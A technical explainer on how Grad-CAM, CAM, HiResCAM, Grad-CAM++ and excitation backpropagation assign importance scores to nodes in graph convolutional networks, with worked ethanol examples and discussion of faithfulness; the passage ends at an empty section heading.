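# Grad-CAM and excitation backpropagation as explanations of graph neural networks

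## Graph convolutional networks and what an explanation of one provides

Grad-CAM and excitation backpropagation are methods for finding which parts of an input a neural network relied on to make a prediction. Both were introduced in 2016 for image recognition, where they mark the regions of a photograph that led a network to label it "cat" or "elephant". Researchers have since applied them to graph neural networks, whose inputs are graphs, which are sets of objects (nodes) with connections between them (edges). Given a trained network, a graph and a possible label, each method assigns every node a number meant to express how much that node mattered. The possible meaning of these numbers depends on how the network computes its answer.

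The networks explained here are graph convolutional networks (GCNs) in the form that Kipf and Welling (2016) introduced in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. A GCN repeatedly mixes each node's features with those of its neighbours and transforms the result with weights that all nodes share.

### A molecule as a graph

Molecules are a natural test case because chemists want to know which group of atoms makes a compound toxic. *Discovering Molecular Functional Groups Using Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (Pope, Kolouri and colleagues, 2019) treats atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Each atom starts with 75 numbers, its node features, which record properties such as atom type, valence and hybridisation (roughly, the geometry of its bonds). For a molecule of N atoms, these features form a matrix X with N rows.

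The bonds go into the adjacency matrix A, which has a row and a column for every atom and holds a 1 where two atoms share a bond and a 0 elsewhere. Kipf and Welling change this matrix in two ways before using it. They connect every node to itself, so that a node keeps some of its own features, and they divide each entry by the square root of the product of the two nodes' degrees. A node's degree is its number of connections, here including the one to itself. The division keeps high-degree nodes from dominating, as Navuluru, Das and colleagues (2026) note in *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation*. The result is the aggregation matrix V:

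V(n,m) = 1 / √(d(n) · d(m)) if n and m share a bond or are the same atom, and 0 otherwise.

Take ethanol without its hydrogens, a chain of two carbons and an oxygen. The degrees are 2, 3 and 2, which gives:

| | from end carbon | from middle carbon | from oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|
| End carbon takes | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Middle carbon takes | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Oxygen takes | 0 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

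The rows of V add up to 0.91, 1.15 and 0.91 rather than 1, so the operation usually called "averaging" is only approximately that. A common variant divides by the receiving node's degree alone and gives true averages.

### The two steps of a layer

One GCN layer computes

F(l) = ReLU( V F(l−1) W(l) ),

where F(0) is the input X, W(l) is a matrix of weights that the network learns in training, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The notation F(l,k,n) stands for the value of feature k at node n after layer l. Pope, Kolouri and colleagues, in *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, a conference paper of 2019, split the layer into two steps:

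F̂(l−1,k,n) = Σ over m of V(n,m) · F(l−1,k,m)

F(l,j,n) = ReLU( Σ over k of F̂(l−1,k,n) · W(l,k,j) )

The upper line is the averaging over neighbours, which moves information between atoms but never mixes different features. For example, the middle carbon's "is oxygen" feature becomes a blend of the "is oxygen" features around it. The lower line is a perceptron, a single layer of artificial neurons, which combines each atom's features into new ones without using any other atom's features. In the networks of Pope and colleagues, the first such perceptron turns 75 features into 128. It uses the same 9,600 weights at every atom, so one network can handle molecules of any size.

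V contains no negative numbers, while W contains both positive and negative ones, so a feature can lower the value of a new feature only in the perceptron. Multiplying by W before V would give the same layer output, but the intermediate values could be negative. Averaging first keeps them non-negative whenever the incoming features are non-negative. Excitation backpropagation requires this because it uses the values to calculate probabilities.

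### From node vectors to a class score

After the last layer L every atom has a vector of features, 512 of them in these networks, but the question is usually about the whole molecule. Global average pooling takes the mean of each feature over all atoms, and a final set of weights w turns the means into one class score per class:

e(k) = (1/N) · Σ over n of F(L,k,n)

y(c) = Σ over k of w(c,k) · e(k)

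The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between scores. With two classes, scores of 5 and 3 give the first class a probability of 88%, and so do scores of 2 and 0. Both explanation methods start from a single class's score, so they can rank an atom highly even if it raises both scores equally and doesn't change the prediction.

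In node classification, the network classifies each node instead of the whole graph. Cora, one of Kipf and Welling's datasets, is a single graph of 2,708 scientific documents joined by citations. The network sorts the documents into seven classes after seeing the labels of only 20 per class. The last layer outputs class scores for every document without pooling, and softmax runs on each document's scores separately. An explanation therefore concerns one node's score, which most of the graph may be unable to affect, whereas in graph classification every node enters the average and could be part of the explanation.

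Pooling and scoring are both sums, so a graph's class score splits exactly into one share per node. An atom's share comes from its last-layer vector, which also contains information about other atoms, so the share does not measure the importance of that atom alone.

### How far a last-layer vector reaches

Each layer lets information travel one edge. Navuluru and colleagues prove that if every layer works only with a node's immediate neighbours, that node's vector after L layers cannot depend on any node more than L hops away. The nodes within that distance are its receptive field. With three layers, every carbon in a benzene ring has the whole ring in its receptive field, since the opposite atom is three bonds away.

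Xu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks*, measured the influence of one node on another by how strongly a small change in the first node's input features alters the second node's last-layer vector. They proved that in a k-layer GCN with true averaging, this influence follows, in expectation, a random walk of k steps, where each step is equally likely to go to any neighbour or to stay put. The proof assumes that all paths through the network are equally likely to be active. No trained network satisfies this exactly, but the trained GCNs they plotted came close to the prediction.

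In ethanol, the three-step walk from the end carbon ends back there with probability 35%, on the middle carbon with 43% and on the oxygen with 22%. So about two thirds of the influence on the end carbon's vector comes from other atoms. In larger graphs, the number of routes matters as well as the distance. *Oversmoothing, Oversquashing, Heterophily, Long-Range, and more* (2025) distinguishes the set of nodes in the receptive field from the tree of computations that produces the vector, in which a node counts once for every walk that reaches the target.

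Grad-CAM normally scores the last-layer vectors, so a high score on the end carbon may be due to the oxygen. Excitation backpropagation carries its scores back through the layers to the input features.

### Heat maps and occlusion

A heat map is the set of scores that a method gives to one graph, usually drawn as colours over the nodes. In a molecular graph, node scores apply to atoms and edge scores to bonds. Edges carry little information in an image, because every pixel has the same grid of neighbours. Baldassarre and Azizpour (2019), in *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks*, point out that the presence of a connection in an irregular graph is itself information, and that methods from image recognition can miss it.

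A heat map is meant to show which parts of the input mattered to the network's prediction. The obvious way to check it is occlusion, which means removing or blanking out part of the input and seeing how the prediction changes. If the heat map is right, removing the highest-scoring atoms should change the prediction a lot, and removing the lowest-scoring ones should change it little.

The result of this check can be hard to interpret on graphs. Deleting the oxygen from ethanol lowers the middle carbon's degree from 3 to 2, which raises the entry of V that links the two carbons from 0.41 to 0.50. The network then combines the remaining atoms' features with different weights, so the change in the score is not due to the missing oxygen alone. Setting the oxygen's features to zero leaves V intact but gives the network an atom of no type. Baldassarre and Azizpour raise the related concern that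 replacing one atom can produce a different molecule or an impossible one, whereas greying out one pixel barely changes a photograph. The score may therefore drop sharply because the input is unlike anything in the training data.

However nodes are deleted, a list of one number per node also cannot show whether a prediction requires two groups together or either one alone. Suppose a network predicts "toxic" only when groups P and Q are both present. Removing either one destroys the prediction, so each appears to deserve all the credit. If the network needs only one of them and both are present, removing either changes nothing, so each appears to deserve none.

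### Plausible and unfaithful explanations

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computed, and plausibility is how convincing it is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish the two in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on language models whose argument carries over to graphs. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model and would perform better, although the highlights had nothing to do with its decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, and they suspect that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when someone, such as a judge, acts on it.

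McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*, invented 16 rules for when a molecule "binds" to a protein, used them to label real molecules, and trained two kinds of graph network on each rule. One rule required a primary amine, an ether and a phenyl ring. For this rule, the graph convolution model scored 0.995 at separating binders from non-binders among molecules held out from training, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Its heat maps scored only 0.70 on the same scale at separating the atoms named in the rule from the rest.

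Either the heat maps were wrong or the model had learned something other than the rule. To find out, McCloskey and colleagues took a molecule that the model gave a 97% chance of binding, altered ring atoms that had received misplaced scores, and added a carbon between them and the amine. The new molecule still satisfied the rule, but the predicted chance fell to 20%. They found at least one such failure for every rule on which the heat maps had scored poorly.

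A tidy heat map that picked out the amine, the ether and the phenyl ring would therefore have looked right to a chemist but misdescribed the model. The untidy heat map led the researchers to a real flaw. They used the heat maps only to decide where to look, so finding the flaw does not show that the score for each atom was right. The heat maps came from integrated gradients, which adds up gradients between a blank input and the real one, not from Grad-CAM or excitation backpropagation.

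The experiment also casts doubt on a popular test, in which researchers plant a known rule in the data and grade explanations by how well they recover it. The grade measures faithfulness only if the network learned that rule, which near-perfect accuracy evidently does not guarantee. Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, reject planted answers for this reason and compare explanations with the model's behaviour instead. Perfect agreement is probably an unreasonable standard, because a heat map always leaves out most of the computation. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest asking how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs.

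### Gradients and relevance propagation

Grad-CAM is a gradient method, and excitation backpropagation is a relevance propagation method. Gradient methods measure how much the class score would change if an input changed slightly, while relevance propagation divides the network's score among the inputs. For a score y = 3a + b with a = 1 and b = 6, the gradient ranks a first, at 3 against 1, but the shares rank b first, at 6 against 3. Grad-CAM sits somewhat between the two families because it multiplies gradients by the features themselves. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) lists both families among the main approaches for graphs, along with methods that perturb the input and methods that fit a simpler model to imitate the network.

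Baldassarre and Azizpour compare a plain gradient method with relevance propagation on a toy network that predicts how a disease spreads between people. When the network predicts that a healthy person will become infected, the gradient method assigns high importance to that same person, because being sicker at the start would have made them sicker at the end. Relevance propagation assigns importance to the sick neighbour and the physical contact between the two people.

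In image recognition, gradient maps and occlusion came first. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, then proposed splitting a classifier's decision into contributions from single pixels. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) presented excitation backpropagation in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. The method assigns the chosen class a probability of one and passes that probability down through positive weights only. With *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) wanted to produce maps that differ between classes, which earlier gradient maps barely did, using far less computation than occlusion. They also wanted to remove a restriction of class activation mapping (CAM), which works only when average pooling comes directly before the final classifier.

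Pope and colleagues adapted both methods to graphs, first in the molecule study they posted in December 2018 and then in the 2019 conference paper, which added graphs of objects in photographs. Their networks put average pooling directly before the classifier, as CAM requires. With this design, Grad-CAM at the last layer produces the same heat map as CAM.

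## How Grad-CAM scores the nodes of a graph

Grad-CAM combines the ideas behind two simpler heat maps. One uses only gradients, and the other, CAM, uses the last layer's features and the classifier's weights. Pope and colleagues adapted all three methods to graphs.

### Input gradients

The simplest heat map measures how strongly the class score responds to small changes in each node's input features:

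Gradient(c,n) = ‖ ReLU( ∂y(c)/∂X(n) ) ‖

X(n) is node n's row of the feature matrix. For an atom with 75 features, the gradient is a list of 75 numbers, each giving the rate at which the class score changes as one feature increases. ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, and the double bars denote the length of the resulting vector (the square root of the sum of squares), which is the atom's score.

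The formula does not multiply the gradient by the feature's value, so a carbon atom can score highly only because making it more like an oxygen would raise the class score. Pope and colleagues also warn that gradient maps tend to be noisy.

### Class activation mapping

CAM works at the other end of the network. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) introduced it for image networks with average pooling directly before a linear classifier. The graph version is

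CAM(c,n) = ReLU( Σ over k of w(c,k) · F(L,k,n) )

The classifier weight w(c,k) is how much the score for class c rises when the average of feature k rises by one. A node therefore scores highly if it has high values for features that raise the class score. In an image network, the last layer is usually a coarse grid, so the map has to be enlarged to the size of the image. A GCN has the same nodes in every layer, so each last-layer vector already belongs to a node of the input graph and the scores need no resizing.

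Many networks have further layers between the pooling and the class score, so they have no single weight w(c,k) for CAM to use. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues note in *Grad-CAM++* (2018) that applying CAM to such a network means training new linear classifiers. The heat map would then describe the modified network instead of the original.

### Replacing the weights with gradients

Grad-CAM gets its weights from the trained network as it stands. For a chosen layer l, it first averages the gradient of the class score over all nodes, separately for each feature:

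α(l,c,k) = (1/N) · Σ over n of ∂y(c)/∂F(l,k,n)

It then multiplies each node's features by these weights, adds up the products at that node, and replaces negative totals with zero:

Grad-CAM(l,c,n) = ReLU( Σ over k of α(l,c,k) · F(l,k,n) )

Grad-CAM requires only that the gradients of the class score with respect to layer l's activations exist, and one backward pass computes them all. The target can also be something other than a class. For example, Selvaraju and colleagues used the method to explain image captions.

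Pope and colleagues differentiate the class score before the softmax. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, found that some software differentiates the probability after the softmax, which is often easier to obtain from someone else's model. With two classes, the gradient of the first class's probability p(1) is

∂p(1)/∂F = p(1) · p(2) · ( ∂y(1)/∂F − ∂y(2)/∂F )

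A map made this way explains the difference between the two class scores, so a feature that raises both equally gets no weight. The gradient for the second class has the same magnitude but the opposite sign, so no node can have a positive score for both classes.

The choice between differentiating the class score and differentiating the probability matters because the probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores. Adding the same number to the weights w(1,k) and w(2,k) for some feature k changes no probability, but it does change the CAM map and the Grad-CAM map made from class scores. Two networks can therefore make identical predictions for every molecule and still have different heat maps. Differentiating the probability removes this ambiguity, but the gradient then contains the factor p(1) · p(2), which can become too small to compute with when one probability is very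 close to 1.

### Why Grad-CAM and CAM agree at the last layer

With average pooling and a linear classifier, the class score is

y(c) = Σ over k of w(c,k) · (1/N) · Σ over n of F(L,k,n)

Each F(L,k,n) appears in this sum exactly once, multiplied by w(c,k)/N. Its gradient is therefore

∂y(c)/∂F(L,k,n) = w(c,k)/N

This is the same at every node, so averaging over the nodes leaves it unchanged and α(L,c,k) = w(c,k)/N. Substituting this into the Grad-CAM formula and taking the positive constant 1/N outside the ReLU gives

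Grad-CAM(L,c,n) = CAM(c,n)/N

*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) gives the same derivation for images, with the number of positions in place of the number of nodes. Pope and colleagues write the two maps as equal, which is true once each is normalised, for instance by dividing it by its largest score. Raw Grad-CAM scores are harder to compare across graphs, because an atom in a 40-atom molecule gets a quarter of the score of an atom with the same last-layer vector in a 10-atom molecule.

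CAM and Grad-CAM agree only for some architectures and layers. *BAGEL* (Rathee, Anand and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of explanation methods for graph networks, measured how far a prediction drops when the network receives only the highest-scoring nodes. For a GCN that classified film reviews, the drop was 0.41 with CAM and 0.02 with Grad-CAM. Maps that differ only by a constant would rank the nodes identically and give the same drop, so the two implementations evidently did not meet the conditions of the proof or treated negative scores differently.

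### What the node scores add up to

A node's CAM score before the ReLU, s(c,n), is N times its share of the class score, so averaging over the nodes gives back y(c):

(1/N) · Σ over n of s(c,n) = Σ over k of w(c,k) · e(k) = y(c)

If the classifier also adds a constant, called a bias, to each class score, the average differs from the class score by that constant, which is not assigned to any node. Apart from this, CAM without the cut divides the class score exactly into contributions from the last-layer vectors. Setting one atom's last-layer vector to zero, with N unchanged, lowers the score by exactly s(c,n)/N.

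Removing the atom from the input has no such predictable effect, because every last-layer vector mixes features from several atoms. For example, suppose a three-layer GCN detects only oxygen. Its single feature starts at 1 on the oxygen and 0 elsewhere, and every weight is 1. Applying the aggregation matrix for ethanol three times gives the middle carbon a score of 0.352 and the oxygen 0.347, so the carbon ranks first even though the network responds only to oxygen. The CAM arithmetic is right, because the carbon's last-layer vector does contribute more to the class score, but this doesn't mean that the carbon's own features mattered.

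Pope and colleagues include the final ReLU to keep only the features with a positive influence on the prediction, so it removes the evidence against the class. If three nodes have scores of 4, 1 and −2 before the ReLU, they average to a class score of 1. After the ReLU the scores are 4, 1 and 0, which average to 1.67, and the third node looks irrelevant although it lowered the class score considerably. The map can also be blank for the class that the network predicted. With class scores of −1 and −3, the network predicts the first class, but every node's score for that class may be negative, in which case the ReLU sets them all to zero. Explaining why a class score was low therefore requires the node scores from before the ReLU.

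### Other pooling and classifiers

The proof used average pooling and a linear classifier. Changing either one affects the gradients at the last layer as follows, ignoring any bias in the linear classifiers.

| Final stage of the network | Gradient for feature k at node n | Sum of Grad-CAM scores before the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, linear classifier | w(c,k)/N at every node | The class score |
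| Sum pooling, linear classifier | w(c,k) at every node | The class score |
| Max pooling, linear classifier | w(c,k) at the node where the feature is largest, 0 elsewhere | Generally not the class score |
| Average pooling, several ReLU layers | Equal at every node, but different from graph to graph | The class score minus a constant that varies between graphs |

Sum pooling changes little. Grad-CAM and CAM then match without any normalisation, and the class score can grow with the size of the graph.

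Max pooling takes only the largest value of each feature across the nodes. Averaging the gradient over the nodes still gives α = w(c,k)/N, as with average pooling, so Grad-CAM produces the same map for both. Suppose a feature has the value 1.0 at one atom and 0.9 at another. For that feature, Grad-CAM gives the second atom 90% of the first atom's score, although setting that second atom's last-layer vector to zero would leave the pooled value unchanged.

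Draelos and Carin found this weakness in image networks that feed every position of the last layer into the classifier without pooling. Such a classifier has a separate weight for each position, so a feature can count for a class in one part of the picture and against it in another. Grad-CAM averages these weights together and can highlight places that the model did not use. Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each gradient by the feature at the same position before adding anything up. For a graph this would be

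HiResCAM(l,c,n) = Σ over k of ∂y(c)/∂F(l,k,n) · F(l,k,n)

When one linear layer follows the last convolutional layer, HiResCAM's products of activations and gradients are exactly the terms that make up the class score, apart from the bias. In experiments on photographs, Grad-CAM often highlighted larger and smoother regions than HiResCAM. For a photograph labelled "potted plant", Grad-CAM made it look as if the model had relied on the plant alone, while HiResCAM showed that it had also used other parts of the picture.

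This criticism does not apply to the last layer of the GCNs that Pope and colleagues used. Average pooling gives every node the same gradient, so HiResCAM and Grad-CAM give identical scores there before negative scores are set to zero. This holds even when several layers follow the pooling, because the nodes affect the class score only through their average.

If the classifier has several layers, its gradient describes the network only near the current input, while the same hidden units remain active. Removing an important group of atoms may switch some units off and others on, and Grad-CAM's weights then no longer apply. The hidden units' biases also contribute to the class score but don't belong to any node.

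### Earlier layers and Grad-CAM Avg

Grad-CAM can score any graph convolutional layer. An earlier layer seems attractive because its vectors are less mixed, but the gradients there differ between nodes. One layer before the last, with average pooling and a linear classifier, the gradient at node m is

∂y(c)/∂F(L−1,k,m) = (1/N) · Σ over n of V(n,m) · Σ over j of W(L,k,j) · w(c,j) · a(j,n)

where a(j,n) is 1 if feature j is above zero at node n in the last layer, and 0 otherwise. The gradient depends on how much other nodes take from node m, which V determines, and on which features are active at those nodes. In ethanol the entries of V in the middle carbon's column add up to 1.15, against 0.91 for each of the other atoms. If all features are active, a unit of any feature at the middle carbon therefore affects the class score about a quarter more than a unit at either end. Grad-CAM replaces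 these separate gradients with their average and loses the difference.

The loss has an exact form. For one feature, let g(n) be the gradient and F(n) the feature's value at node n. Then

Σ over n of g(n) · F(n) = N · (mean of g) · (mean of F) + N · (covariance of g and F)

The left side is what HiResCAM assigns to the feature over the whole graph, and the first term on the right is what Grad-CAM assigns to it before the cut. Grad-CAM omits the covariance, which is large when a feature matters most at the nodes where it is strongest. In a GCN whose layers have no biases, scaling all of a layer's features by a positive number scales the class score by the same number (again apart from the classifier's bias). The HiResCAM products at any layer therefore add up to the class score, apart from that bias, while Grad-CAM scores from earlier layers generally do not add up to it.

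At the last layer, Grad-CAM accounts exactly for the class score, but each atom's vector there also contains information from other atoms. Choosing an earlier layer reduces this mixing but makes Grad-CAM's weighting of the vectors less accurate.

Pope and colleagues also tried averaging the maps from all L layers, a variant they call Grad-CAM Avg:

Grad-CAM Avg(c,n) = (1/L) · Σ over l of Grad-CAM(l,c,n)

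Grad-CAM Avg applies the ReLU to each layer's map before averaging, so a negative score in one layer can't offset a positive score in another. A node gets a zero only if it has a zero in every layer, so Grad-CAM Avg can never highlight fewer nodes than the last-layer map. The formula doesn't put the layers on a common scale, so a layer with large scores can dominate the result.

### Predictions about a single node

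Grad-CAM runs into more serious trouble when the network classifies individual nodes. In Kipf and Welling's network for Cora, which has no pooling, the score of document t for class c is

y(c,t) = Σ over m of V(t,m) · Σ over k of W(L,k,c) · F(L−1,k,m)

The gradient for feature k at document m is V(t,m) · W(L,k,c), which is zero unless m is t or one of t's neighbours. Averaging it over all N documents gives W(L,k,c) · r(t)/N, where r(t) is the sum of row t of V. Only the factor r(t)/N depends on t, and it is the same for every feature, so normalising the map removes it.

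Grad-CAM therefore gives the same map for a class when applied to the last hidden layer, whichever of the 2,708 documents it is meant to explain, so documents that cannot affect the prediction may score highly. Leaving out the averaging would solve this, because V(t,m) would then set the score of every document outside the neighbourhood to zero. Rathee and colleagues include CAM and Grad-CAM in their comparison on film reviews, where the network classifies whole graphs, but report no results for either in their tests on single nodes.

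### Grad-CAM++ and graphs of cells

In *Quantifying Explainers of Graph Neural Networks in Computational Pathology*, Jaume, Pati and colleagues (2020) applied Grad-CAM to graphs whose nodes are cell nuclei in breast tissue and whose edges join nearby nuclei. Their network averages the node vectors after three layers and passes the result through a two-layer classifier, so CAM has no single set of weights to use. Their method, GraphGrad-CAM, uses the score of the predicted class and, like Grad-CAM Avg, averages the maps from all layers.

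They also adapted Grad-CAM++, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues designed for photographs containing several objects of the same class. Chattopadhyay and colleagues imagine three features that detect parts of an object and cover 15, 4 and 2 pixels of an 80-pixel map. If the gradient is 1 where a feature is present and 0 elsewhere, Grad-CAM gives the features weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, and the smallest part fades from the map. Grad-CAM++ counters this by giving each position its own coefficient β. In Jaume and colleagues' graph version, the weight of feature k becomes

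α(l,k) = (1/N) · Σ over n of β(l,k,n) · ∂y/∂F(l,k,n)

β(l,k,n) = D2 / ( 2 · D2 + S(k) · D3 )

D2 and D3 are the second and third derivatives of y with respect to F(l,k,n), and S(k) is the sum of feature k over all nodes. In a network made of linear and ReLU layers these derivatives are zero, which would make β zero divided by zero. Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore pass the class score through an exponential first. If g(k,n) is the gradient of the score before the exponential, the formula simplifies to

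β(k,n) = 1 / ( 2 + S(k) · g(k,n) )

Lerma and Lucas dispute the derivation because the equation meant to determine β has infinitely many solutions, and because the derivation treats β as a constant although it depends on the features. They also computed β for 10,000 photographs in a standard image network and found that it was usually close to 1/2. A nearly constant coefficient has almost no effect on a normalised map. In rare cases the denominator came close to zero, and β exceeded a million in magnitude.

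The original Grad-CAM++ also discards negative gradients, and Lerma and Lucas attribute its better results on images mainly to this. Some software discards them too but calls the method Grad-CAM. In a GCN with average pooling and a linear classifier, discarding negative gradients removes every feature that counts against the class. The remaining weights and features are all non-negative, so the final ReLU changes nothing.

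There is even less reason to expect Grad-CAM++ to help on graphs with average pooling. The last-layer gradient is the same whether or not a node has the feature, so features present at few nodes do not lose weight the way they do in the 80-pixel example. β is also the same at every node. With a linear classifier, S(k) · g(k,n) equals w(c,k) · e(k), the feature's own contribution to the class score. When many features share the score, most of these contributions are small compared with 2, so β is again close to 1/2. Jaume and colleagues' formula, as printed, also keeps the negative gradients, which brings it even closer to ordinary Grad-CAM. Their Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ maps were very similar.

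### A version for brain networks

In *DS-GCNs*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2020) trained a graph network to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. Its nodes are 116 brain regions, and its edges measure how closely the activity of two regions rises and falls together. Xing and colleagues call their explanation method Grad-CAM, but they multiply each region's features by that region's own gradient instead of averaging the gradients over nodes, which makes the method closer to HiResCAM. They also differentiate the probability of Alzheimer's instead of the score before the softmax.

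Leaving out the average makes sense for this network. Every brain in the study has the same 116 regions, whereas molecules differ in size and their atoms have no fixed order. The fully connected layers after the graph layer can therefore treat the same feature differently in different brain regions, and averaging the gradients would hide those differences. However, Draelos and Carin's guarantee does not apply here, because it covers only one fully connected layer and this network has three.

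The map's average score across the test subjects was highest in the left hippocampus. Alzheimer's disease is known to damage the hippocampus, so the result is plausible, but Xing and colleagues did not test whether the network's predictions depended on that region.

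## How excitation backpropagation scores the nodes of a graph

Excitation backpropagation (EB) scores a network's inputs using a random walk that runs backwards through the network. The walk starts at the chosen class and moves down one layer at a time, from each unit to one of the units that feed into it. The more one of these units raised the value of the unit above, the more likely the walk is to move to it. An input's score is the probability that the walk ends there.

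Zhang and colleagues took the idea from Selective Tuning, a model of human visual attention in which the units of each layer compete and the winner passes the signal on. That competition is deterministic, so each unit is either selected or not. Excitation backpropagation chooses the winner at random, with stronger units more likely to be chosen, which gives graded scores.

### The rule and the Markov chain

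Suppose unit i receives the activations a(j) of several lower units through weights w(j,i), and let w⁺ stand for a weight with negative values replaced by zero. The walker moves from i to j with probability

P(j | i) = a(j) · w⁺(j,i) / Σ over j′ of a(j′) · w⁺(j′,i)

The weight expresses what unit i responds to, and the activation expresses how strongly that thing is present. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. If it is zero, Zhang and colleagues set all the probabilities to zero, and the walk stops before it reaches the input. The total probability of reaching j is

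P(j) = Σ over i of P(j | i) · P(i)

This is an absorbing Markov chain, a random process in which each step depends only on the current state and which ends in one of a set of final states, here the inputs. If the matrix Q holds the step probabilities between all the other units, the expected number of visits to each of them is an entry of

I + Q + Q² + … = (I − Q)⁻¹

A feedforward network has no loops, so the walker visits each unit at most once, and the expected number of visits to a unit equals the probability of visiting it. Nobody needs to build this matrix in practice, but it shows that the scores are a linear function of the starting probabilities. The contrastive version of EB relies on this linearity.

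The actual computation goes layer by layer. For a layer with weights W, input activations A and probabilities P arriving from above, it has five steps:

1. Replace the negative entries of W with zero to get W⁺.
2. Run the layer forward with these weights: X = W⁺ᵀ A.
3. Divide the arriving probabilities by X, entry by entry: Y = P / X.
4. Send the result backward through the same weights: Z = W⁺ Y.
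5. Multiply by the activations, entry by entry, to get the new probabilities: A · Z.

Every neural network library already provides the operations in steps 2 and 4. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives a version in a few lines of code that copies the layer, clips its weights and sets its bias to zero. ReLU needs no separate step because each ReLU has a single input, so the probability passes through unchanged. A unit that ReLU has set to zero receives no probability.

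### Two assumptions about the units

Zhang and colleagues assume that activations are never negative, since the formula could otherwise produce negative probabilities. ReLU guarantees non-negative activations in hidden layers. They also assume that each unit detects something and that a higher activation means more confidence in the detection. They cite as support studies of image networks, in which units in low layers respond to edges and colours and units in high layers respond to objects and body parts.

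The second assumption is less safe for molecules, where the absence of something can matter as much as its presence. Suppose a network classifies a molecule as harmless because it contains no nitro group. The unit that detects nitro groups is at zero, so the walker cannot reach it, and EB distributes all the probability among atoms that had little to do with the decision. For the same reason, the explanation depends on how the data encode a property. Only aromatic atoms can receive probability through a feature "is aromatic", and encoding the property as "is not aromatic" would let probability reach the other atoms instead.

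### Four backward passes

Pope and colleagues apply the rule to each stage of a GCN in turn. They set the probability of the chosen class to one and begin with the classifier:

p(e(k)) = e(k) · w⁺(c,k) / Σ over k′ of e(k′) · w⁺(c,k′)

They label this pass "softmax", but it uses only the classifier's weights, not the softmax's exponentials or the other class's score.

Global average pooling comes next. Each pooled feature passes its probability to the atoms in proportion to their values for that feature:

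p(F(L,k,n)) = F(L,k,n) / (N · e(k)) · p(e(k))

The remaining two passes repeat for every graph convolutional layer, from the last to the first. In the perceptron, the walker stays at the same atom and changes features:

p(F̂(l−1,k,n)) = Σ over j of [ F̂(l−1,k,n) · W⁺(l,k,j) / Σ over k′ of F̂(l−1,k′,n) · W⁺(l,k′,j) ] · p(F(l,j,n))

In the averaging over neighbours, it keeps the feature and may change atoms:

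p(F(l−1,k,n)) = Σ over m of [ V(m,n) · F(l−1,k,n) / F̂(l−1,k,m) ] · p(F̂(l−1,k,m))

Every atom then has one probability per input feature. Pope and colleagues average these probabilities to get the atom's score, while Zhang and colleagues add them up. With 75 features, averaging makes a molecule's scores total 1/75 instead of one, but this difference disappears when the map is normalised.

The two passes through a layer can be combined into one step. Multiplying the two fractions cancels F̂(l−1,k,n) and leaves the general rule for a single linear layer with weights V(n,m) · W(l,k,j). In matrix form, with F the layer's input and P the probabilities at its output, the steps are X = V F W⁺, Y = P / X, Z = Vᵀ Y W⁺ᵀ, and finally F · Z.

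In a three-layer GCN, the walker moves along a bond or stays put three times, so it can end up to three bonds from the atom where it entered the last layer. If a feature has the same value at every atom nearby, only V determines the step, and with true averaging this is the random walk that Xu and colleagues used to describe influence in a GCN. The features change this walk because the walker can never step to an atom where the current feature is zero. In the oxygen-detecting network for which CAM ranked the middle carbon first, every walk must end on the oxygen.

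EB also works for node classification, where Grad-CAM gave the same map for every document in Cora. The walk starts at the score of one document and can reach only documents within L hops of it. For max pooling, Zhang and colleagues send all of a pooled feature's probability to the position with the largest value, so an atom with a value of 0.9 gets nothing from that feature if another atom has 1.0. A tiny change in the input could switch which atom receives the probability. For this reason, *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* recommends sharing the probability in proportion to the values, even when the network takes the maximum.

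### The denominator in the averaging pass

The averaging pass above differs from the published formula. When the walker is at F̂(l,k,m), it is at the average that atom m computed for feature k. The inputs to this average are the values at the source atoms n, weighted by how much m takes from each. The denominator must therefore be

Σ over n of V(m,n) · F(l,k,n) = F̂(l,k,m)

which the network has already computed on the way up. Kipf and Welling's V is symmetric, so V(n,m), as Pope and colleagues write it, is equally correct. In the variant with true averages it is not symmetric, and the order of the indices matters.

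The conference paper prints V(n,m) · F(l,k,m) inside the sum, with the value at the receiving atom m where the value at the source atom n should be. The October 2019 version of the molecule study by Pope and colleagues has the same error. Since F(l,k,m) does not depend on n, it comes out of the sum, and the probabilities leaving atom m then add up to

F̂(l,k,m) / ( F(l,k,m) · Σ over n of V(n,m) )

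This equals one only in special cases, for example when all the atoms around m have the same value. If m lacks the feature and a neighbour has it, the printed formula divides by zero. In ethanol, this happens at the middle carbon for the feature "is oxygen". Any bond between atoms of different elements causes the same problem, so code that followed the printed formula would fail on most organic molecules. Presumably the error is only in the typesetting and did not affect the experiments.

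### Negative features, biases and signed edges

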